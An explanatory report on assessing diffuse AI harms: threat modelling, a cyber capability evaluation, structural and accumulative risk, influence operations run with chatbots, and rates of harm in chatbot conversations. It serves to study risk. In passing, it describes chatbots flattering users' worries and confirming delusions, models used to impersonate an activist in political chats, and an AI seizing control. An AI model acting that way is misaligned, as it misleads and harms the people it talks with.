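# Assessing diffuse harms from AI: persuasion, economic disruption and the erosion of institutions

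## How an assessment is derived from a threat model

AI risk assessment means estimating what harm an AI model could contribute to, how severe that harm would be and how likely it is, so that a developer or regulator can decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. Some harms are discrete events, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital network. Others, such as a slow loss of public trust in the courts, are diffuse, which means that they add up from many small effects across people, uses and time, and that removing any single step would not prevent them. Developers worked out their main assessment method on discrete harms, and assessing a diffuse harm requires understanding that method first.

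The method comes from ordinary risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides the process that international standards prescribe into planning, identifying risks, analysing their likelihood and consequences, judging whether they are acceptable, and reducing them until they are. Threat modelling falls mostly under identification and analysis. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that company practice with "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones, often departs from those standards and may even undermine them. The industry is young, and its practice has far less experience behind it than risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

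### Actor, pathway, bottleneck

A threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause a harm with an AI system (the actor), and by which steps (the pathway). The actor might be a criminal gang, a state intelligence service or, in some threat models, the AI system itself. The pathway includes a bottleneck, which is a step that the harm requires and that is hard enough to limit how often the harm occurs. In online bank theft, for example, writing the software to break in is a bottleneck because most people who would like to steal the money don't know how to do it.

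An AI model matters to such people to the extent that it gives them uplift, which is how much more an actor can do with the model than without it. Measuring uplift requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened without the model, and the choice of baseline changes the answer. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rulebook for severe risks, uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. An assessor could instead measure marginal risk, which is what one new model adds to the risk that other available models and tools already pose. Marginal risk will usually be smaller. Google considers it later, when deciding whether its safeguards are good enough for release.

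A capability threshold is a level of model ability that, once reached, calls for set safeguards. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. For each one, it also sets an alert threshold, a slightly lower test result that warns that a model may soon reach the capability threshold. Companies test at intervals, so without this gap a model could pass the capability threshold between rounds of tests.

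Other AI developers also work the way Google does. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of AI developers, describes an emerging consensus among member firms on cyber thresholds and how to test for them. The Forum advises companies to write detailed scenarios that name the attacker, the weaknesses exploited, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. It recommends that they then look for the stages where an attacker would need AI help or gain a great deal from it.

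### A worked case: Gemini 3 Pro and cyberattacks

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, published with the model in November 2025, shows the whole sequence. Its scores are now out of date, since *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in that model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The cyber chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still follows the same procedure, starting with threat models and ending with an assessment against the threshold.

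Google asked how far a model could reduce the cost of a high-impact cyberattack. To answer this, it needed to know what such attacks already cost, so its staff studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous fifteen years, including ransomware, data theft, state espionage, self-spreading worms and attacks on critical infrastructure. For related work on the costs, Google refers readers to a paper by its own researchers, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025). The paper gives details of thirteen attacks, including the Stuxnet worm of 2010, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service.

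Rodriguez and colleagues recruited ten of Google's offensive security experts. Each expert took two of the attacks and estimated how many days of work and how much direct spending it would take to repeat each phase. To make the estimates comparable, all the experts assumed the same attacker, a Google security specialist of median skill working without AI tools. Seven attacks received two sets of estimates, and the paired experts could revise theirs after considering each other's reasoning. Six attacks received one set, which a second expert then commented on. The researchers converted days to dollars using a salary of $500,000 and counted as a bottleneck any phase that made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

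The seven phases come from a model of cyberattacks that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed. The table gives the estimates of Rodriguez and colleagues, with shares rounded to whole numbers.

| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks (of 13) where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information on the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization | Builds the malicious software | 9 | 36% |
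| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to make it run | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | Sets up a channel for remote orders | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys | 5 | 18% |

These estimates are informed guesses by a few people with one employer, and a single case can change them a lot. The 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign alone raises the average cost of the final phase from $16,500 to $525,000. The prominence of weaponization is better supported, since it was a bottleneck in nine attacks of quite different kinds.

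Google also estimated what proportion of the work in each phase AI could foreseeably automate. If a phase accounts for a share *s* of an attack's cost, and AI can do a fraction *a* of the work in it at negligible expense, the attack becomes cheaper by *s* × *a*. The total saving is the sum of those products over all seven phases. On the averages above, a model that did half the work of weaponization would make an attack about 18% cheaper, while one that did all the work of installation would make it 3% cheaper. A tester with limited time will therefore learn most by testing the expensive phases.

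Google used the attacks to identify four skills to test: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools, and operational security, which means staying hidden during and after the operation. It built 50 challenges around these skills with an outside firm and graded 12 of them as hard, at the level of an experienced professional. The challenges are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text inside a computer system. Each isolates one bottleneck task, such as writing code to exploit a known vulnerability. The model worked as an agent that could run commands and scripts, search the web and revise its plans as it went.

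Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, while the preceding Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. Google gave the model 75 attempts at each challenge and counted a single success as a solution, so the figure measures what the model can do at its best, not how reliably it does it. This is a defensible choice for assessing misuse, as attackers can often try again too. On two of the 11, the model found a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, concluded that the model could probably have succeeded the intended way, and left both in the count. Gemini 3 Pro also had better tools than its predecessors, so the increase from six to 11 is an imperfect measure of progress.

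Google had expected these exercises to become too easy for models and had commissioned a harder set of 13 challenges, each simulating an entire attack. The model must, for instance, survey a target, break in, map the network behind the first machine and then break into another machine on that network. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the challenges from end to end.

The model's result of 11 out of 12 put it over the alert threshold. Given its other result, 0 out of 13, Google judged that it was still short of the Critical Capability Level, which requires enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google released the model and kept its safeguards against cyber misuse in place. It did not publish a score that would count as reaching either threshold. Instead, cybersecurity experts reviewed the results and decided whether the model had reached them.

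No one in this sequence observed an attacker with and without Gemini. The solved challenges are, as Google describes them, a measurable proxy for a harm that nobody can measure directly. More direct evidence is possible in some fields. For biological risks, Google looked at preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices who had AI models to help with laboratory tasks against novices who had only the internet. Such a trial measures uplift directly, at least for the laboratory part of the pathway.

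### Why a failed test is reassuring

The result of zero out of 13 matters because of how Google sets its thresholds. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the threshold as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model must have to follow one of them. Without that link to harm, the failure could be very weak evidence that the model is safe.

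If the set is minimal, every capability in it is necessary, so a model that lacks any one of them cannot take an actor down the path, however good it is at the rest. Gemini 3 Pro had most of the separate skills at a professional level but could not yet chain them into a complete attack, and on this reasoning that gap alone kept it from taking an actor down the path. Google concludes more generally that a model that reaches none of the thresholds poses an acceptable risk, because it should not have the capabilities required to contribute substantially to the severe scenarios.

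The inference depends on two premises. The first is that the analysts have found the main paths; a model can fail every test and still help with an attack that nobody foresaw. The second is that the testers brought out the model's full capabilities; outsiders may later put more effort into the model, or build better tools around it, than the company did. Google uses a safety margin in case either premise is wrong. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it applies safeguards as though the model had.

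### What the method takes for granted

This method depends on features that cyberattacks happen to have, one of which is an identifiable actor. Nobody can estimate costs without first specifying whose costs they are. That is why ten experts had to imagine the same median specialist, and why Google's threshold for chemical and biological weapons specifies attackers with low to medium resources.

The actor follows an ordered path, so an analyst can divide it into phases and estimate the resources each one requires. Real attackers improvise, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect them to change their methods as AI reduces the resources needed for some phases more than others. The seven phases are a simplification even for cyberattacks, though evidently a workable one.

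That path includes a hard step that the attacker must complete. If the attacker could avoid the step, a model that failed the test might still help with the alternative route, so the failure would be weak evidence that the model can't help the attacker. The 10% rule is a rough guide to finding this step, because it identifies expensive phases, and attackers can sometimes avoid an expensive phase.

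Finally, the path ends in a recognisable harmful event. Each of the thirteen attacks has known victims and a rough date, so the researchers could list them and work backwards. Nobody disputes that the attacks took place or that they did harm, but the size of the harm was harder to establish. Rodriguez and colleagues note that companies may overstate their losses, because revenue can move elsewhere without disappearing, while damage further down the supply chain tends to be undercounted.

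The method is less precise when there are no past events to work from. In the same 2025 report, Google considered the risks of AI that automates AI research, found the threat models abstract and without historical data, and did not try to quantify them. It set the thresholds for those risks by overall judgement.

Three other harms that people fear from AI are diffuse. Mass persuasion is the use of AI to change what very large numbers of people believe or do, either by honest argument or by manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their reasoning. Google has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a systemic risk. Economic disruption means lost jobs, lower pay and careers that never start, as AI takes over tasks that people are now paid to do. The erosion of institutions is a gradual decline in the competence or independence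 of bodies such as courts, legislatures and the press, or in public trust in them.

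## Why some harms have no single step to test

A cyberattack fails if any necessary step fails, but mass persuasion, job loss and the decline of institutions have no single step whose failure would prevent them. A tester therefore can't rule out these harms by showing that an AI system fails at one step.

### A product and a sum

Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker who reaches each step has a probability of passing it of 0.9, 0.9, 0.05, 0.9 and 0.9 respectively. The chance of completing the attack is the product of these probabilities, about 3.3%. If an AI model raises the probability of passing the hardest step from 0.05 to 0.5, the chance of completing the attack grows tenfold, to about 33%. If the model instead makes success at one of the other steps certain, the chance grows by only 11%, to about 3.6%. Making success certain at all four easier steps would raise it only to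 5%.

The hard step matters because its probability has room to rise. Raising a probability from 0.05 to 1 multiplies the product of the five probabilities by twenty, while a probability of 0.9 can't double. If a step is impossible, the product is zero, which is why Google can be reassured when its model fails a test of that step.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, describes a leading proposal for quantifying AI risk that breaks an attack into a chain of steps. An assessor estimates how often someone starts an attack, how likely they are to complete the chain and how much damage follows, and can then look for the bottleneck. Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An attacker who is good at one step, for example, is probably good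 at the next. The paper covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some ways of losing control of AI, but not labour displacement.

A diffuse harm is closer to a sum of the harms from many channels through which AI reaches people, such as an app, an employer or a news feed. Each channel's harm is the number of people exposed multiplied by the average effect on each of them. With a thousand equal channels, blocking one removes only 0.1% of the total, so a model that shows no effect when tested in one channel could still do nearly all the harm it would have done otherwise. A 10% larger effect in every channel raises the total by 10%, even if the change in any single channel is too small for an experiment to detect.

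Real channels are unequal, and their effects can reinforce or offset each other, so the sum is only a first approximation.

### What breaks the method

No single step is necessary for these harms, because each can happen in several ways. A translator might lose work because a publisher buys an AI translation service, because the publisher's own staff start using a chatbot, or because rival translators use AI to take on twice as many jobs at half the price. If a developer prevented its model from being used in one of these ways, the translator would still be about as likely to lose work.

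Nobody in that example wants to hurt the translator, either. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the term "threat modeling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. Chin classes attacks with cyber, biological or nuclear weapons as intentional harms that follow a linear path from a single agent, and a gradual loss of human control as an unintentional, non-linear harm that results from many agents interacting. AI companies mostly test for linear, single-agent harms. Uplift is also a poor warning sign when there is no hostile actor, because it can be the benefit a firm is paying for, such as being able to answer its customers' questions with half the staff.

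When a harm builds gradually, analysts have no single event to work back from. Chin's example is carbon emissions from data centres, which do damage continuously. The baseline for comparison also changes over time. Jackson and colleagues expect that as people build AI into their operations, it will become harder to find out what attackers could do without it. This problem is worse for a harm that takes ten years to appear, because by then there may be few comparable workplaces or newsrooms left without AI.

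Some harms reinforce themselves through a loop of causes. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a possible loop in which disinformation disrupts society and so raises unemployment, unemployment alienates people, and alienated people become more susceptible to disinformation. If each trip around such a loop adds half as much harm as the one before, the total is twice the initial harm. If each trip adds 90% as much, the total is ten times the initial harm, and at 95% it is twenty times. A small error in estimating one link can therefore double the estimated total. Adaptation weakens the loop, for example when displaced workers learn new skills or employers find new tasks for them. Standard Bayesian networks, which risk modellers use to map causes and their probabilities, can't represent loops directly because their arrows can never lead back to where they started.

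Different harms also affect one another. Bales suggests that growing inequality might make people more open to disinformation, in which case separate studies of jobs and of persuasion would each miss part of the damage. Ten harms form 45 pairs, and an assessor would need evidence on every pair that might matter. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, also distinguish the simple aggregation of individual harms from collective harm, where a social or institutional function collapses. For example, when so many people distrust a court that its rulings no longer settle disputes, people who still trust it also lose a way to resolve theirs.

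Finally, people disagree about what counts as harm. Ransomware clearly harms a hospital, but other cases are disputed. In Indonesia's 2024 election, Prabowo Subianto, a former general whom critics accuse of many human rights abuses, campaigned with likeable AI-generated cartoon avatars of himself and won. Writing about the case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept that reasonable people can disagree about whether AI campaign material is legitimate. Lawmakers and companies also have trouble deciding what counts. The EU's AI Act reserves the term "systemic risk" for the most advanced general-purpose models, but Hacker and colleagues object that less advanced models can also cause large-scale manipulation or discrimination. OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework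 in 2025, while Google's framework covers it.

A harm need not have all six of these features. For instance, Chin treats the damage from data-centre emissions as linear, although it is gradual and unintended. The more of these features a harm has, the less a test of any one step can reveal about it.

### From structural risk to polycrisis

Researchers described harms of this kind well before ChatGPT. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last link in the causal chain, either the person who misused the system or the system that malfunctioned, and that both assume a change in one agent's behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. They proposed a structural perspective for the many situations in which such a change would leave the risk about the same.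 They noted that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, the railways helped to bring about the war even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see similar mechanisms in AI that makes it attractive to replace workers with machines, or that makes personal data easier to collect and sell.

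Society also influences AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared it would be oversensitive and make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

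The Uber crash was plainly an accident as well, which exposes a weakness in the idea. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, notes that some researchers think most AI risks are inherently structural. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a category defined by the importance of structural causes would have vague boundaries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called their proposal a perspective, and it is safer to use it as one. An assessor does not need to categorise a harm before asking whether changing one agent's behaviour would prevent it.

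*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could lead to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent AI seizes control. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse. Greenhouse gas emissions work in a similar way, since each one seems minor but together they change the climate.

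Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and lost rights have left societies fragile when a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down markets that were already unstable and set off unrest among people who no longer trust what they hear. A company's cyber tests cover this sort of attack, but the same attack would presumably do much less damage to a healthier society, so the tests would miss most of what made it catastrophic.

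Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that a realistic picture, however complex, lets people design better monitoring, and proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. This is a good reason to want such monitoring, but it doesn't establish that anyone could do it well, and Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie.

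Bales gives a more concrete account of how harms could compound. In the polycrisis model, AI will cause several distinct harms that interact, making them much worse together than the sum of each in isolation, and the result will be severe enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. The central mechanism is damage to society's capacity to respond. Unemployment and inequality could provoke unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid at its peak left Britain's health services with little spare capacity. Rich people could shield themselves from the damage and lose interest in repairing it, while disinformation could prevent everyone else from agreeing on what has gone wrong.

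This mechanism is useful to an assessor even if the catastrophe never comes, because many harms get worse when the capacity to respond declines. That capacity is therefore reasonable to measure, even though it is not a step in any one pathway. Bales claims only that the model is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong. Interactions could also reduce harm, for example if a dramatic AI accident led to careful regulation that prevented other damage. It is an open question whether they make matters better or worse on balance. One of Bales's routes to catastrophe, in which people hand more and more decisions to AI, is close to what other researchers call gradual disempowerment.

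### The hidden-bottleneck objection

A sceptic can reply that the sum leaves out how hard it is to reach people, hold their attention and win their trust before persuading them. AI may not help much with any of that. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that distributing misinformation is the key bottleneck for influence operations, and that generative AI has lowered the cost of creating it but not of distributing it.

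They tested this view on the 78 uses of AI that *WIRED* magazine collected from elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For each of the other 39, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. If they are right, AI has raised the probability of successfully making deceptive content from about 0.9 to about 1.

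*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) adds evidence that attention and trust are scarce. Spending in the 2024 US election cycle exceeded $15 billion. Yet a review of 40 field experiments, cited in the paper, estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. If professional campaigns with that much money struggle to change votes, a larger supply of cheap messages probably won't change many either.

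This evidence is good but limited. *WIRED* could collect only cases that somebody noticed, and most of the uses were pictures, recordings and videos made for an audience, which are quite different from a long private conversation with a chatbot. The technology has also advanced since 2024. *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) warns that the absence of catastrophe that year "should not be mistaken for stability".

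Even where such limits are real, they can serve as the bottleneck in a test only if every route to the harm passes through them, which varies from case to case.

The objection holds for a covert influence campaign. A government that secretly wants to sway a foreign election needs accounts that platforms won't remove and an audience that will listen. Good writing was never the obstacle, so an assessor can write an ordinary threat model and should test whether an AI model helps to create accounts, evade moderators and build a following. The assessor should also repeat the test, because these steps could become easier. *Disinformation with LLMs*, a post on the newsletter *Interconnects*, points out that language models might shift the balance between producing content and moderating it.

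The objection fails for ordinary use, where millions of people choose to ask a chatbot about politics or their health. They use their own accounts, read the answers attentively, and in many cases trust them. If the answers lean slightly in one direction, the influence reaches all of these people without anyone having to distribute it. Small risks to very many people can then add up to more harm than large risks to a few, which epidemiologists call the prevention paradox.

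The supply side may have a different bottleneck, however. If half of all users rely on one model, that model accounts for half the exposure, and its developer could remove much of the harm by correcting it. Hacker and colleagues describe such a model as a single point of failure, whose biases could spread into hiring, lending and content moderation at once. This is a good reason to test the most widely used models first. But a good result for those models doesn't show that the others are safe, and correcting one model achieves less if its rivals learned the same bias from similar data.

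The speed of adoption can't serve as the single step to test for job losses, because thousands of firms decide separately when to reorganise around AI, and a delay at one does little for workers at another. A developer also can't predict how fast firms will adopt a model by testing what the model can do. Adoption speed is still worth tracking after release, because it affects how severe the disruption will be at any given time. Firms need money and time to reorganise, and slow adoption gives workers a chance to retrain. But a slow start is weak evidence that the losses won't come.

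Distrust is an even less dependable safeguard when the harm is the erosion of institutions. People who doubt everything they see are hard to fool with a fake video but also hard to convince with a real one. Kapoor and Narayanan are otherwise sceptical about AI misinformation, but they count as a real danger the "liar's dividend", which lets powerful people dismiss genuine but embarrassing footage as AI-generated. Courts and the press depend on people accepting genuine evidence, so the distrust that protects the public from persuasion also damages these institutions.

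## Harm from ordinary use and harm from malicious actors

A person who wrongly believes that a vaccine is dangerous may have got the idea from a covert propaganda campaign, or from a chatbot that agreed with every worry the person typed. The damage is the same, but measuring it requires different methods. A campaign has organisers, so investigators can look for it and trace how far its material spread. In the chatbot's case nobody meant any harm, and the conversation is one of a vast number, so the practical method is to estimate how often such conversations mislead people and multiply by the number of conversations.

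Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, similarly distinguishes intentional from unintentional harm, based on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public record of harm involving AI. Hoffmann acknowledges that real cases fall along a spectrum, since a developer may not intend a harm but may recklessly ignore it. The database also covers ordinary use poorly because it depends on news reports of separate incidents. It contains little about harms that build up without a distinct incident, such as the effect of AI companions on people's relationships.

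### Counting and grading influence operations

An influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion or political decisions while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, look for customers who use their models for these operations, ban them and publish some of the cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine operations. Their organisers included governments, state media, firms that sell influence to paying clients and an opposition movement in exile.

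Both companies grade operations on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo published in 2020. *The Breakout Scale* sorts operations by how many platforms and communities their material reaches and by who passes it on. Analysts can observe these things as soon as the material is online, so the scale avoids the much harder task of measuring whether anyone's behaviour changed, as its publisher, Brookings, points out. The table sets Nimmo's categories beside the grades Anthropic gave to eight of its nine operations.

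| Category | How far the material spreads | Anthropic's cases |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | 1 |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | 3 |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | 3 |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it | 1 |
| Five | Celebrities or political candidates repeat it | 0 |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | 0 |

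The amount of text an operation produces with AI is a poor guide to its category. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of what Anthropic found drew little visible engagement, and the operation stayed in Category Two. The only Category Four operation relied on a single account in the Central African Republic, whose Russian-speaking user wrote for an established FM radio station. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report from the research firm Graphika, finds that AI has increased the speed and scale at which such campaigns are produced. Kapoor and Narayanan's point about distribution seems to hold for these operations.

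A grade also describes the whole operation, not just what AI added to it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) places a fake think tank at the lower end of Category Three, mainly because its Telegram channels had about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. ChatGPT's main contribution was promotional posts on social media. Of 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the think tank's website, 34 were copied from elsewhere.

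### What these reports miss

Companies can report only the operations they detect, and they choose which to publish. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. If next year's report describes more operations, that could be because there were more, because Anthropic got better at finding them, or because it decided to publish more. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people running an operation may use different AI models for different stages, so each company may see only part of it.

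After an operation publishes its material, Anthropic can no longer observe it directly and has to rely on public evidence. One operation, which Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic couldn't confirm that the testimony reached its audience or affected policy, so it put the operation in Category Three, which is too low if the testimony did influence a decision.

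The scale is least informative about operations that seek a few people's trust instead of a large audience. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style, and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. This was a Category Two operation, like the French agency's unread articles, although it may have influenced its targets far more. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that try to go viral. It proposes a framework that also covers private conversations with AI and gradual efforts to join a community, which coordinated AI personas could carry out.

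### Rate times volume

The basic estimate of harm from ordinary use is the rate of a problem multiplied by the volume of use. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so a problem that occurs for one weekly user in 10,000 affects more than 100,000 people a week. But if each conversation had a one-in-10,000 chance of showing the problem, a developer who tested the model on 1,000 typical conversations before release would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. The developer would need to test about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

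The total number of harmful cases can rise even as a model improves, if people use it more. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often the longer they have had it. If a problem occurs at half the rate per conversation but the number of conversations triples, the number of cases rises by half.

A problem that affects 100,000 people each week could affect anywhere from 100,000 people in a year, if they are the same people every week, to 5.2 million, if they are different people each week. The weekly rate is also uncertain, because there are too many conversations for people to read, and the classifier that developers use instead, usually another language model, makes errors. Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000 users, and the classifier flags every real case but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. In a million users, it will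 flag 100 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, making the problem look about eleven times as common as it is.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In the largest published application of this method to beliefs and decisions, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation could plausibly have one of these effects.

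A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem, found in one conversation in 1,300, was distortion of reality, for example when Claude confirmed a user's delusion that the government was plotting against them. Severe potential to distort value judgments, where users systematically hand their moral decisions to the AI, occurred in one in 2,100, and severe potential to distort actions in one in 6,000. Mild cases of each type were far more common, at one in 50 to one in 70, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

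The rate for severe distortion of reality would give 76,000 such conversations a day if there were 100 million conversations daily, a volume that Sharma and colleagues use for illustration. Rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

Some transcripts contained evidence of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message may not tell the chatbot.

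The estimates are rough in other ways too. The classifier came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because rating a moderate case as severe counts as agreement. Sharma and colleagues also looked at single conversations with one company's product, and warn against treating the rates as precise. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because Claude, its users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

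### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, cited the first rate alongside ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. With that many users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so their sizes can't be added.

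With a billion users, the same rates would give 700,000 and 1.5 million. But this assumes neither the users nor the detection method has changed since 2025, and OpenAI warned its estimates might change materially. It also said it had to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases.

Most importantly, these estimates of distressed ChatGPT users include many people who would have been unwell anyway, so they don't measure how many people ChatGPT has distressed. To estimate harm, an assessor would also need to know how often such users get a bad answer and how much worse off it leaves them. OpenAI gave only a relative figure for how often this happens, estimating that an update to GPT-5 had led to 65% fewer answers that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

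The research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. In August 2026 it reported that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggle with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide.

### Many people at small risk

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose illustrated the prevention paradox with Down's syndrome in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985). Each mother under 30 had a very low risk of having an affected baby, but there were so many of these mothers that they had half of all affected babies. Mothers aged 40 and over had a far higher individual risk but had only 13% of the affected babies.

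The same arithmetic applies to AI. If an influence operation reaches 10,000 people and misleads one in ten, it misleads 1,000. If a chatbot has a billion users and misleads one in 10,000, it misleads 100,000, a hundred times as many. The operation might still do more damage, for instance if it targets only election officials, so counting cases is only a first step.

Rose also saw why it is hard to persuade people to accept this kind of prevention. A measure that greatly benefits a population may offer very little to each person who takes part. Most people who wear a seat belt on a given day, for example, will not crash. Likewise, most chatbot users would notice only the inconvenience of a safeguard. How much to focus on high-risk groups depends on how concentrated the risk is, and in the Claude data it is fairly concentrated in a few personal topics.

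### When individuals gain and the group loses

Adding up individual cases can also make a harm look like a benefit, or the reverse. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. They randomly assigned each writer to work alone, to receive one story idea from the language model GPT-4, or to receive up to five. Another 600 people then judged the stories without knowing how the writers had worked.

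The judges rated stories about 8% more novel and 9% more useful when the writers could request five AI ideas. The usefulness rating included whether a story was suitable for publication. The least creative writers gained the most. But stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another than stories people wrote alone.

To find this loss, an assessor has to compare people's work across the group. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time would miss it, because nothing goes wrong in any single conversation. The experiment is weak evidence about politics, since it involved very short stories and writers who could not converse with the model. Still, it is possible that if millions of people consulted the same chatbot about a policy, each would become better informed while the range of arguments in public debate narrowed.

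### Gross harm and net harm

One objection to all these estimates is that they leave out benefits. Suppose a chatbot leaves 15,000 of 1.5 million distressed users worse off and 75,000 better off. A headline about the 15,000 would be accurate, but taking the chatbot away would do more harm than good.

The objection holds when the question is whether people should have the chatbot at all, since that depends on the net effect. It is much weaker when a developer is deciding what to fix. If better answers would protect the 15,000 without hurting the 75,000, the benefits don't justify leaving the fault in place. A net benefit also does little for the people who were harmed, who may not be the ones who gained.

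Estimating the net effect requires comparing users with similar people who did not use the chatbot, through a randomised trial or a natural experiment. User satisfaction is a poor substitute. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average when users had apparently acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know the belief was false.

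### What follows for safeguards

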